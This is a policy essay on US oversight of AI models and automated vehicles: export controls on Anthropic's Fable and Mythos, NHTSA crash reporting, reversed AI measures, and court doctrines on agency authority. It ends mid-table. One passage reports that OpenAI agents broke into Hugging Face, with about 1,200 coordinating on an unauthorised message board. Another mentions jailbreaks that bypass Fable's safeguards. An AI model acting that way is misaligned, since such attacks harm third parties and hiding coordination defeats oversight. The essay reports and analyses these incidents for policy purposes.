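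As of 10 September, the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Within days the government gave the non-profit Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that around the end of October the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The framework remained unpublished in November.

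Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments, two of the questions Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. They also cannot tell whether the review has found any dangerous faults since August. An uneventful autumn could mean that testers caught problems before release, or that they asked for very little.

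### What disclosure would let outsiders judge

Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access. With these, a company could see what officials expected. The group is not asking for the classified tests or thresholds. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the government's hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them, and describing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers.

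To show whether the June controls reduced any danger, Commerce would need to supplement the rules with something like a public vehicle defect report. The report could state the type of harm Commerce feared, when it received the evidence, which tests CAISI ran and what made the final safeguards acceptable. Members of Congress asked for part of the record within a week of the ban. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked Commerce to identify its legal authorities and explain whether it had followed the process for notifying the public and consulting other agencies.

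The most useful test would compare Fable before and after the fix with other models available on 12 June. Independent evaluators with security clearance could give each model the same hacking tasks and publish only the overall scores. If Fable with its safeguards bypassed did no better than GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, the withdrawal protected very few people. If it completed attacks that the others could not, and the new classifier stopped them, the case for the ban would be strong. The evaluators should also measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work.

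Commerce could separately say whether it had confirmed a China-linked group's suspected access to Mythos. Such access might justify the controls on Mythos even if the jailbreak in Fable turned out to be trivial.

Detailed disclosure is possible after a security incident. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research released their analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have verifiable evidence about powerful AI systems rather than having to accept them on "institutional faith". The same standard could apply to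 the government's decisions about those systems.

A log of every review would help answer the charge of favouritism. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon when Commerce acted, though a White House official told Axios that the two matters were unrelated. Officials could record when each model was submitted, what weaknesses testers found, what restrictions they requested and when they approved release. They could publish the log after a few months, with sensitive details removed. Readers could then check whether other companies' models with equally serious jailbreaks stayed on sale, which would suggest officials had singled Anthropic out, or were all restricted too, which would make the June ban look much more like safety enforcement.

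## Whether agency oversight survives a change of government

The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks, under one president. Lasting oversight must also survive a change of president. The handover from President Biden to President Trump in January 2025 is the best test so far, because both vehicle and AI measures went through it. NHTSA kept its crash reporting order, with lighter terms, but dropped a planned national programme for automated vehicles. Across the government, the new administration undid at least four of its predecessor's AI measures.

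### Four versions of the crash reporting order

NHTSA first sent the order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The agency obtained a six-month emergency approval for the order's paperwork from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), then applied again through the normal process. It has since amended the order three times.

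| Version | Issued | Took effect | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 June 2021 | Ten days after NHTSA served each company | Reports on serious crashes within one day, and on other ADS crashes monthly |
| First amendment | 5 August 2021 | 12 August 2021 | No substantive change to the crash reporting requirements |
| Second amendment | 5 April 2023 | 15 May 2023 | Five days instead of one if the only trigger was a tow or an airbag |
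| Third amendment | 24 April 2025 | 16 June 2025 | Five days for all serious crashes, and fewer reports of minor ones |

The order's survival was in doubt only before its third amendment. In December 2024 Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the order. Tesla, whose chief executive Elon Musk was a leading donor to Trump's campaign, opposed the reporting requirement. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also mentions public speculation about repeal, but concludes that the amendment kept the order's basic structure.

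The new administration could have ended crash reporting by letting the 2023 version of the order expire. According to the law firm Honigman, that would have happened in April 2026, so officials had only to wait fifteen months. Instead they issued a new version, which restarted the three-year period and runs until April 2028. Their decision to renew the order is stronger evidence that oversight can survive a change of government than a failure to repeal it would have been.

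Officials presented the new version as relief for companies. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said it would let them "spend less time on unnecessary process" (Wolfe, 2025, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*). Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new terms dropped some reports and did little about crashes that companies fail to report.

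In 2026 NHTSA had to renew OMB's approval for the information collection, and it started late. The existing approval dated from 6 March 2023 and lasted three years, but NHTSA did not publish its first notice until 4 March 2026, and it then had to allow sixty days for comments before it could apply. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) described the collection as "currently approved". By late May NHTSA was asking for a "reinstatement", the usual term when an approval has run out.

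The approval had therefore probably lapsed for some weeks, during which a company might have been able to refuse to report without risking a penalty. At least some companies apparently kept reporting, since NHTSA published data up to 15 May. NHTSA received fourteen comments on the renewal, most of them supportive, and decided to keep the order unchanged.

Unlike the order, a regulation would not expire, and NHTSA has been planning one since before the 2025 amendment. Before that amendment, according to Honigman, the agency expected to publish a proposal in November and to consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and mileage. The plan appeared again in September 2025, when Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda* (2025) noted that the rule might widen the reporting duty. It was still on the agenda in July 2026, according to Sidley's *The Department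 of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but NHTSA has not published a proposal.

Executive Order 14192 may be an obstacle to turning an agency order into a regulation. It requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten to repeal, and the converted order would count as a new regulation even if companies' duties stayed the same. NHTSA could avoid the problem if OMB agreed to class the rule as deregulatory, as it has done with several other vehicle rules.

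### The withdrawal of AV STEP

NHTSA proposed a more ambitious scheme, AV STEP, on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. Participation would have been voluntary. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) called the scheme an "interim boost to regulatory oversight" while the agency gathered the data it needed to write performance standards.

A company would have applied to the programme with a safety case, which an independent assessor would have examined. NHTSA would then have set terms for the company's operations, but acceptance would not have certified that a vehicle was safe. The company would have reported regularly and after certain events, and NHTSA would have published much of this material. The programme would have had two levels, one for vehicles with trained staff ready to intervene and one for vehicles without them.

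NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. The agency expected few companies to join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, objected that the programme should be mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and about how the programme would fit with state rules.

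The prediction of low participation is plausible. A driverless taxi built from an ordinary car can already go on the road without NHTSA's permission, so its maker would have gained little except a better reputation by accepting more scrutiny. Companies that needed exemptions had a stronger reason to join, because AV STEP offered them a special route. But in April and June 2025 NHTSA made exemptions easier to get outside the programme, which weakened that reason. These changes cannot be the whole explanation, because the industry had already made its complaints by the time comments closed in March.

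Part of the idea has returned. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that when the agency exempts an automated vehicle from federal standards, it can now set operating terms in a separate authorisation and revise them later. A company might begin with slow vehicles in one district, then ask to expand as its software improves. NHTSA can also change the terms if a safety problem appears. The authorisation resembles a permit, but it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption.

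AV STEP was easy to abandon because it was still a proposal. If NHTSA had finished the rule in 2024, the new administration would normally have needed a second rulemaking to repeal it. But even a finished rule could have stayed in force with hardly any members in the programme.

### Four reversals in AI policy

The four AI measures differed in legal form, and officials ended each of them in a different way.

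| Measure | Adopted | Ended | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | A new executive order |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidance on hiring software | May 2022 and May 2023 | Late January 2025 | Removal from the agency's website |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guidance on credit algorithms | May 2022 and September 2023 | 12 May 2025 | A notice in the Federal Register |
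| FTC order against Rytr | December 2024 | 22 December 2025 | A decision by the commission |

Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial capacity for national defence. Commerce ran a pilot survey and, on 11 September 2024, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on his first day in office, before Commerce had finished the rule.

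If Commerce had completed the rule, revoking Biden's order would not have repealed it, and the department would have had to do that separately. Because the rule was unfinished, the government lost the only general power it was using to make developers report on frontier training. About sixteen months later, the administration that had revoked the order asked developers to voluntarily provide early access to their models under Executive Order 14409.

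The employment guidance explained how old discrimination law applies to software that screens job applicants. One document used a rough test called the four-fifths rule. If a program passes 60% of men and 40% of women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. That is below four-fifths, so the employer should check whether the program discriminates unlawfully. The guidance also warned that an employer could be liable for software that another company designed. The guidance was not binding, so the commission could remove it without changing any employer's legal duties.

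The credit guidance covered the reasons lenders must give when they reject an applicant. In its 2022 circular, the bureau said lenders had to give these reasons even if their algorithms were too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that lenders could not choose the nearest reason on a standard form if the real one was different. The bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents, and said one aim was to reduce compliance burdens. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires specific reasons, but lenders no longer have the bureau's explanation of how that requirement applies to AI.

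Rytr sold a writing assistant with a tool for generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool invented details its users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced huge numbers of reviews likely to be false. The final order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials. Two of the five commissioners had voted against the case, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. Under him, the commission reopened and set aside the order, saying the complaint had not met the legal test and the order burdened AI innovation.

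The FTC's binding order against Rytr lasted only a year, even though such an order is stronger than guidance. The FTC Act lets the commission reopen its own orders when the public interest requires it. An order against one small company also had few defenders outside the agency.

The new administration kept some of the AI measures it inherited in 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up under Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June and continued to test models. In April the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced Biden's instructions on how federal agencies should use AI, but kept the requirements for chief AI officers and for extra checks on high-impact uses.

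### What might explain survival

The crash reporting order has a specific statutory basis, costs little, informs NHTSA's routine work, produces public data and has some industry support. Because it had all of these advantages, its survival alone cannot show which of them mattered, but the other cases help to separate their effects.

A statutory power gives officials a legal basis for continuing oversight if they want to, but it does not make survival likely. The Safety Act expressly lets NHTSA order companies to file reports, so new leaders did not need to find another legal basis for requiring them. The FTC also had express power over deceptive and unfair practices, yet it dropped the Rytr order. A specific statute is not always necessary either, since CAISI survived without one of its own.

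A light compliance burden does not ensure that a measure survives a change of government. Commerce expected its AI rule to cover no more than 15 companies and take about 5,000 hours a year, roughly a quarter of the hours that crash reporting needs. The employment guidance created no separate paperwork. Neither survived, but the far more expensive rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars remains in place. The burden probably affects a measure's terms more than its survival, and the 2025 changes to crash reporting fit that pattern.

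NHTSA staff use crash reports to decide which vehicles to investigate, and in July 2026 the agency called the order requiring those reports effective. Ending the order would have made the agency's own job harder. Commerce did not yet use its AI reports regularly, because it was still designing the reporting system. Regular use does not always protect a program, however. Federal agencies had for decades taken action against hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage one group, but officials stopped this enforcement because they objected to its purpose.

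Public data create supporters outside the agency. Consumer groups, state officials and researchers had reasons to defend the crash files, but few people outside government had seen the AI training reports. Even so, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of billion-dollar disasters in 2025, which insurers and journalists relied on. NHTSA's exemptions for research vehicles survived without a similar public dataset. The agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025, and has since opened the programme to American-built ones.

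Companies wanted that exemption programme, and the new administration expanded it within months. AV STEP lacked such support. However, the crash order survived despite Tesla's opposition, and the duty to report ended even though leading AI developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would share safety information. Industry support seems to help a measure grow, but a government can proceed without it when officials want the measure for their own reasons.

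Those reasons may be the best explanation. The Department of Transportation wants a single federal approach to automated vehicles, and NHTSA argues that keeping federal crash reporting helps replace differing state requirements. Abolishing its own reporting system would have weakened the department's case for displacing the states' systems. CAISI similarly suited an administration worried about foreign competition and cyberattacks. The discrimination guidance conflicted with the new president's policies, so its low cost and legal basis did little to protect it.

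Political usefulness was not enough by itself. AV STEP could also have supported a national approach, but it had no participants, staff routine or data that anyone would miss. The cases are too few, and too closely tied to one administration, to measure how much each advantage contributed. They suggest that a measure is most likely to survive when new officials can use it for their own aims and would immediately lose something by ending it.

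### Measures that remain on paper

A legal duty can remain in force while the agency responsible for it does less. The crash-reporting order named 106 companies in 2026, down from 114 in its previous version, though some of the 114 had closed or left the business. The order became narrower in 2025, but companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

Enforcement also continued. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many crash reports months late. The inquiry is better evidence than the order's text that oversight survived in practice, because NHTSA was acting against a company that had wanted the order gone. The order's third version also lets NHTSA penalise companies for failing to report under earlier versions, even though the terms have since become easier. But an inquiry has little effect on a company unless it leads to a penalty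 or better reporting.

Employment law offers a contrast. In 1991 Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act that employers can be liable for hiring methods that disadvantage a group without good reason, even unintentionally. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then arranged to close its pending complaints of this kind by the end of September. The law had not changed, but a rejected applicant who blamed biased software could no longer expect the commission to pursue a claim of unintended discrimination.

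A new administration can also weaken a completed safety rule before carmakers have to comply with it. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking, and NHTSA finished the rule in 2024, with compliance due from September 2029. The Trump administration moved to delay the deadline by two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Sidley reported that the administration also planned to relax the tests. The rule is still in place so far, but cars sold during the delay may lack the protection it was meant to guarantee.

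Researchers could test whether oversight survives in practice by comparing several years before and after a change of president. For crash reporting, they could track the share of late reports, the number of investigations that cite the reports, the penalties NHTSA imposes and the number of specialists who read the reports. A fall in only one figure might not mean that oversight had weakened. Penalties, for example, might fall because more companies were reporting on time. If late reports increased while penalties and specialist staff fell, the order would still be in force but would have little practical effect.

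### The argument for rules that are easy to change

Some people would see the order's impermanence as an advantage. NHTSA has learned which reports it needs by collecting them, and it can act on that knowledge by amending the order. If the original terms had been in a regulation, even a small correction such as ending duplicate reports could have taken years. NHTSA needed about three years, from the first request for comments, to adapt its crash protection standards to vehicles without drivers.

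This argument is stronger for AI. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order was a reasonable way to identify the largest models in 2023, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A fixed threshold could eventually cover ordinary models and miss dangerous ones trained more efficiently. Officials need to be able to revise such thresholds without waiting for Congress.

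Congress could require companies to report serious incidents and let an agency set the deadline, form and thresholds. The AV Safety Data Act, which Michael Brooks supported in January, would give crash reporting this kind of statutory basis. A future administrator could then change the reporting deadline from five days to three or ten, but could not lawfully let the reporting order expire. Congress would need to set some limits on the agency's discretion, because a high enough threshold would end the duty in practice.

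A statute would not guarantee enforcement, as the employment cases show. Agencies can also fail to issue the rules Congress orders. The 2021 law that required automatic braking also required the department to issue a standard for technology that detects drunk drivers, and the department missed the November 2024 deadline under Biden. It did so more because of doubts about whether the technology was ready than because of a change of president.

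An unenforced statute still has some value, because the next administration can resume enforcement without starting again, and in some fields private citizens can sue in the meantime. In May 2025 a federal judge let job applicants pursue a collective age discrimination claim over Workday's screening software, months after the commission had removed its AI guidance. The crash order offers no such fallback, because if it lapsed, companies could stop filing these reports, and nobody could later recover evidence that they had never collected.

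### What the next change of administration would reveal

The crash order expires in April 2028, nine months before the next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029, so the present administration must decide again whether to keep it. If officials renew the order or finish the regulation, they will show that they kept it in 2025 for more than reluctance to start a dispute in their first months. If they let it lapse, a new president could quickly issue another order, but it could not recover the data missed in between.

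A regulation finished late in a president's term can be easy to overturn. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules that agencies finished in roughly the last months of the previous session, and the Senate minority cannot filibuster the vote. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. NHTSA hopes to complete its standards for driving competence before Trump's term ends. If it finishes them in the autumn of 2028, a hostile Congress and president could remove them more thoroughly than a new administrator could remove an order. Finishing by that spring would largely avoid this risk.

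A change of party would provide better evidence than another Republican administration. So far, a Democratic administration has created the crash order and a Republican one has relaxed it. A Democratic successor might restore the one-day deadline and the reports on crashes in which a Level 2 car needs a tow. That would support the sufficiency view's prediction that officials adjust old tools but keep their core. But if the order's terms changed with every president, the crash figures would be hard to compare over time.

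The exemptions for automated vehicles will test whether industry support helps a policy survive a change of government. NHTSA expanded them through letters and interim guidance, which a new administrator could withdraw as easily as the last one issued them. By 2029, however, companies may have built factories and fleets that depend on the exemptions. If a sceptical administration kept the exemptions but tightened their operating terms, that would suggest that private investment can protect a policy that is legally easy to reverse. If it withdrew them, companies would have good reason to insist on a statute next time.

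The next president could revoke Executive Order 14409 in a day, as Trump revoked Biden's AI order. If developers kept giving CAISI early access to their models afterwards, they would probably be getting something they valued from the tests. If they stopped at once, that would suggest the voluntary scheme had depended on the threat of export controls or on favours from officials. A new administration might also publish the scheme's criteria and records, which would let outsiders see whether the companies that joined early had gained an advantage over those that did not.

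## Who authorised the agency and who can challenge it

Oversight can outlast a president and make products safer without being legitimate. A company may fairly ask who gave officials their power, and an injured person may ask why officials did not use it sooner. Most arguments about the legitimacy of agency action can be reduced to five tests: statutory authority, fair procedure, published rules and reasons, equal treatment, and a way to challenge the action.

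### Why each test matters

Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. NHTSA's engineers may understand braking software better than any senator does, but voters did not choose them and cannot remove them. When NHTSA cites a section of the Safety Act, it relies on a decision by members of Congress, who are accountable to voters.

Fair procedure means that officials hear from the people a decision will affect before they make it, partly out of respect and partly to catch mistakes. For example, a carmaker can tell NHTSA that a proposed test gives different results in the rain, which the agency might otherwise learn only after the rule takes effect.

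A judge cannot assess an agency's decision without knowing the reasons for it. NHTSA lost a leading case on this point, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that the agency had not properly explained why it cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. NHTSA was free to change its policy, but it had to give reasons that fitted the evidence. An agency must therefore explain a decision to remove a rule as fully as a decision to adopt one.

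No agency has the staff to bring a case against every offender, so equal treatment means that officials can give a safety reason for pursuing one company and leaving its rival alone. If they can't, companies will put their effort into pleasing officials instead of fixing faults.

Being able to challenge an agency's decisions gives the other four tests practical force, since a right to comment achieves little if nobody can sue when the agency ignores the comments. Challenges also have to be resolved quickly. If a court overturned an agency's block on an AI model after two years, the model would already be obsolete.

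### Clear authority for major questions

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move the country's power generation away from coal. The Clean Air Act required the agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". Under the major questions doctrine, the Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a step of such economic and political importance, even if the statute's words could be stretched to cover it.

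The doctrine poses little danger to crash reporting. The Safety Act expressly gives NHTSA the power to demand reports, and the order costs companies an estimated $2.4 million a year, whereas the power plan would have cost billions. Recalls are also safe because Congress wrote the recall duty into the Act. A requirement that NHTSA approve cars before they go on sale would be vulnerable, since the Act relies on manufacturers to certify their own cars.

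NHTSA's authority to set the planned standards for driving competence is less certain. Setting performance standards is the agency's central job, but a state could object that a test of obedience to traffic law takes over the states' role in licensing drivers.

The doctrine is the main obstacle to basing an AI licensing system on general statutory language. If the FTC declared it "unfair" to release any frontier model without the commission's approval, judges would probably doubt that Congress granted that power in 1938, when it first banned unfair practices.

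*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2026, concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. President Trump had used it to put tariffs on imports from all trading partners. Six justices held that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax. No earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA, and the justices treated this as strong evidence that it contains none.

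Only three of the six justices in the majority applied the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for those three, refused to make an exception for emergency laws and repeated an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine.

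The decision ended tariffs under IEEPA but left alone the powers that the Act names, such as blocking transactions and prohibiting exports. It does not directly govern the June controls on Anthropic's models, because the Commerce Department relied on a different statute. A challenger could use its reasoning to argue that Commerce had also read a new power into an old statute. Commerce could answer that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, whereas Congress expressly gave the department control over exports. Only three justices applied the doctrine, and the case was about tariffs, so nobody can be confident how the Court would apply it to national security.

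### Judges, juries and commissioners

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case brought by herring fishers who objected to paying for observers on their boats, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by using the word "reasonable", and judges then check that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion.

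NHTSA's view that driving software counts as "motor vehicle equipment" is its position most open to legal challenge. The Act's definition includes "any system, part, or component" of a vehicle as originally manufactured, which fits software installed at the factory. It fits an app that the owner adds later less clearly, although the definition also covers accessories. The FTC is more vulnerable to challenge because its AI cases depend on the meaning of "unfair", and judges need not accept its view that a company acts unfairly by failing to test a facial recognition system.

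The third case, *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), limits agencies' power to impose fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury, because the claim resembled an old common-law suit for fraud and the fine was a punishment.

*Jarkesy* does not affect reporting orders, recalls or orders to stop a practice, since none of them is a fine. The FTC already has to go to federal court for civil penalties, and NHTSA obtained its $1.5 million penalty from Cruise by agreement. Commerce is more exposed because it can impose civil penalties for export violations after an in-house hearing. It could argue that exports fall under an exception the Court kept for matters such as customs and immigration.

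*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, gave the president more control over the FTC. The law had let a president remove a commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection violates the Constitution, and overruled a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar protections at dozens of other commissions are probably vulnerable to legal challenge. On the same day, the Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors.

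The FTC kept all its powers to investigate, demand reports and issue orders. But a president can now dismiss a commissioner for bringing a case against a friendly company, or for refusing to drop one. NHTSA's administrator was never protected from such dismissal, so nothing has changed for the crash reporting order and recalls. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural laws such as the Paperwork Reduction Act. A president who controls the FTC must therefore still follow them.

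*Slaughter* also complicates a popular proposal for AI, an independent authority to test and perhaps license models. Two weeks before the decision, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described Congress as the only branch able to establish and fund one. Congress can still do so, but if the authority enforces the law against private companies, Congress probably cannot protect its leaders from dismissal by the president. It could require a quorum, or at least one vote from the minority party, before the authority acts. Either rule would make the authority harder to misuse but slower in a crisis.

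### The crash reporting order

The crash reporting order has the clearest authority of any measure discussed here, but it went through less procedure than a rule would have. People outside the agency get their main regular chance to object when NHTSA seeks to renew the order's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

That process has some substance, since NHTSA published answers to the 14 comments it received in 2026. However, review under the Paperwork Reduction Act mainly covers whether information is useful enough to justify the burden of collecting it. In a rulemaking, NHTSA would have to defend the whole scheme, and a court could strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Fourteen comments is also a small number for an order that names 106 companies. Most were supportive, so those affected may have been content with the order, or many of them may not have noticed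 the request.

The order does well on the remaining tests. Its terms are public, and every named company faces the same deadlines. A company that thinks the order exceeds NHTSA's authority under the Safety Act can sue the agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

### Recalls and FTC orders

Manufacturers seldom use their right to contest a recall. NHTSA's private pressure on them leaves little public record, but the recall report does disclose the fault and the remedy. A company also has a real alternative to giving in, because it has the right to a hearing and a court case.

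The public has less power to challenge NHTSA than manufacturers do. Anyone may petition the agency to investigate a defect, and it must answer within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. But in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a federal appeals court held that judges could not review such a refusal. A parent in Austin who thought NHTSA was too lenient with Waymo could therefore demand an explanation but could not get a court to overrule the agency.

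The FTC's authority rests on much broader wording, although Congress narrowed it in 1994 by writing the present test for unfairness into the statute. A company that contests a case gets a hearing and can challenge the final order in a federal appeals court. Critics object that the same commissioners vote to bring a case and later judge it.

Most companies settle, as Rite Aid did over facial recognition. The FTC publishes the complaint and proposed order and normally takes comments for 30 days, so rivals can see what the commission considers unfair. They may still wonder how long it will hold that view, since *Slaughter* makes it easier for a president to arrange reversals like the one in the Rytr case.

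### Was access to Fable an export?

The legal basis for the export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, is much less certain. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's letter cited both the regulation on military intelligence users and a provision on emerging technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

That provision, in section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets Commerce control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It can start with interim controls, including a notice to one company that it needs a licence. But the process for identifying the technology must "include a notice and comment period". Commerce sent its letter three days after Anthropic released the models, without seeking public comment on them. It could cite its 2018 request for comments on AI as a broad category, or argue that interim controls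 exist for cases too urgent for comment. But the 2018 request was very general, and to rely on urgency Commerce would have to explain how the models count as "identified" without a comment period.

Commerce also had to show that using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, its own export bureau had concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. An unfinished bill is weak evidence of what an existing statute means, but Commerce would have more difficulty dismissing its own bureau's opinions.

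Harvard Law Review also points to the regulations, which do not treat showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the version a machine runs) as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce might argue that access to a model should count as an export because users can copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. The essay argues that distillation is no better a reason to count access as an export than reverse engineering is to count showing object code as one.

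Commerce's best argument is that some of a model's answers are arguably "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested this reading in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and called the legal framework "facially plausible". If a model gives a foreign user working code for a cyberattack, the answer might qualify. But most users were asking for recipes, translations and help with spreadsheets. To justify banning those answers too, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

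The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who describe export rules as "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties". No part of that description fits a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Based on the material now public, the claim that ordinary access was an export looks weaker than Commerce's claim to control the weights.

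### The exemption from ordinary review

Anthropic, which received the letter, could not use the normal remedies. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, exempts export control functions from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce therefore did not have to take comments on the letter, and Anthropic could not ask a court to set it aside under the APA as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Such exemptions reflect a reasonable concern that public notice would let a foreign buyer obtain the goods before the control took effect.

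There are still some ways to challenge the letter. Commerce must hold a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but Anthropic could have obtained that hearing only by disobeying the letter and risking prosecution. The export rules allow an appeal to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, who works for the secretary who signed the letter. A company can also go to court with a constitutional claim or a claim that officials acted wholly outside their statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second kind to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

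The exemption also makes the effect of *Loper Bright* less certain. The Supreme Court based that decision largely on the APA's section on judicial review, which does not apply to the export statute. Judges might still interpret the statute for themselves, since interpreting law is their job, but Commerce could argue for more deference than NHTSA would get.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable and has employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court, arguing that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other law. Diana Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, before a judge had decided that question.

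### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

National security law can let companies challenge an agency's decision in court. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. One of the statutes the Pentagon used lets a company petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic did so on 9 March, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

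In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026 with one judge dissenting, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Anthropic lost, but the court heard both sides and published its opinion.

A month earlier, Anthropic had won a broader case in the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government had to produce the administrative record behind its actions, and Judge Rita Lin called that record "slim". She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it due process. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her conclusion that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

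Lin's finding makes it more plausible that officials also singled Anthropic out in June, but does not prove it, because Commerce is a different department and was responding to a specific report from Amazon. Rozenshtein, however, noted reports that the government had no plans to control rival models with comparable abilities. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Brian Egan could not tell why Commerce had chosen Anthropic's models, and said the department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the controls selective treatment of a "disfavored firm".

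Slow court review remains a problem even where Congress allows a challenge. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, while Fable was unavailable for 19 days. A lawsuit can cut short a brief ban only if a judge suspends the ban within days, and judges are reluctant to do that when officials cite national security.

| Test | Crash reporting order | Vehicle recall | FTC order | June 2026 export controls |
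|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority from statute | Explicit | Explicit | Broad words, narrowed in 1994 | Disputed |
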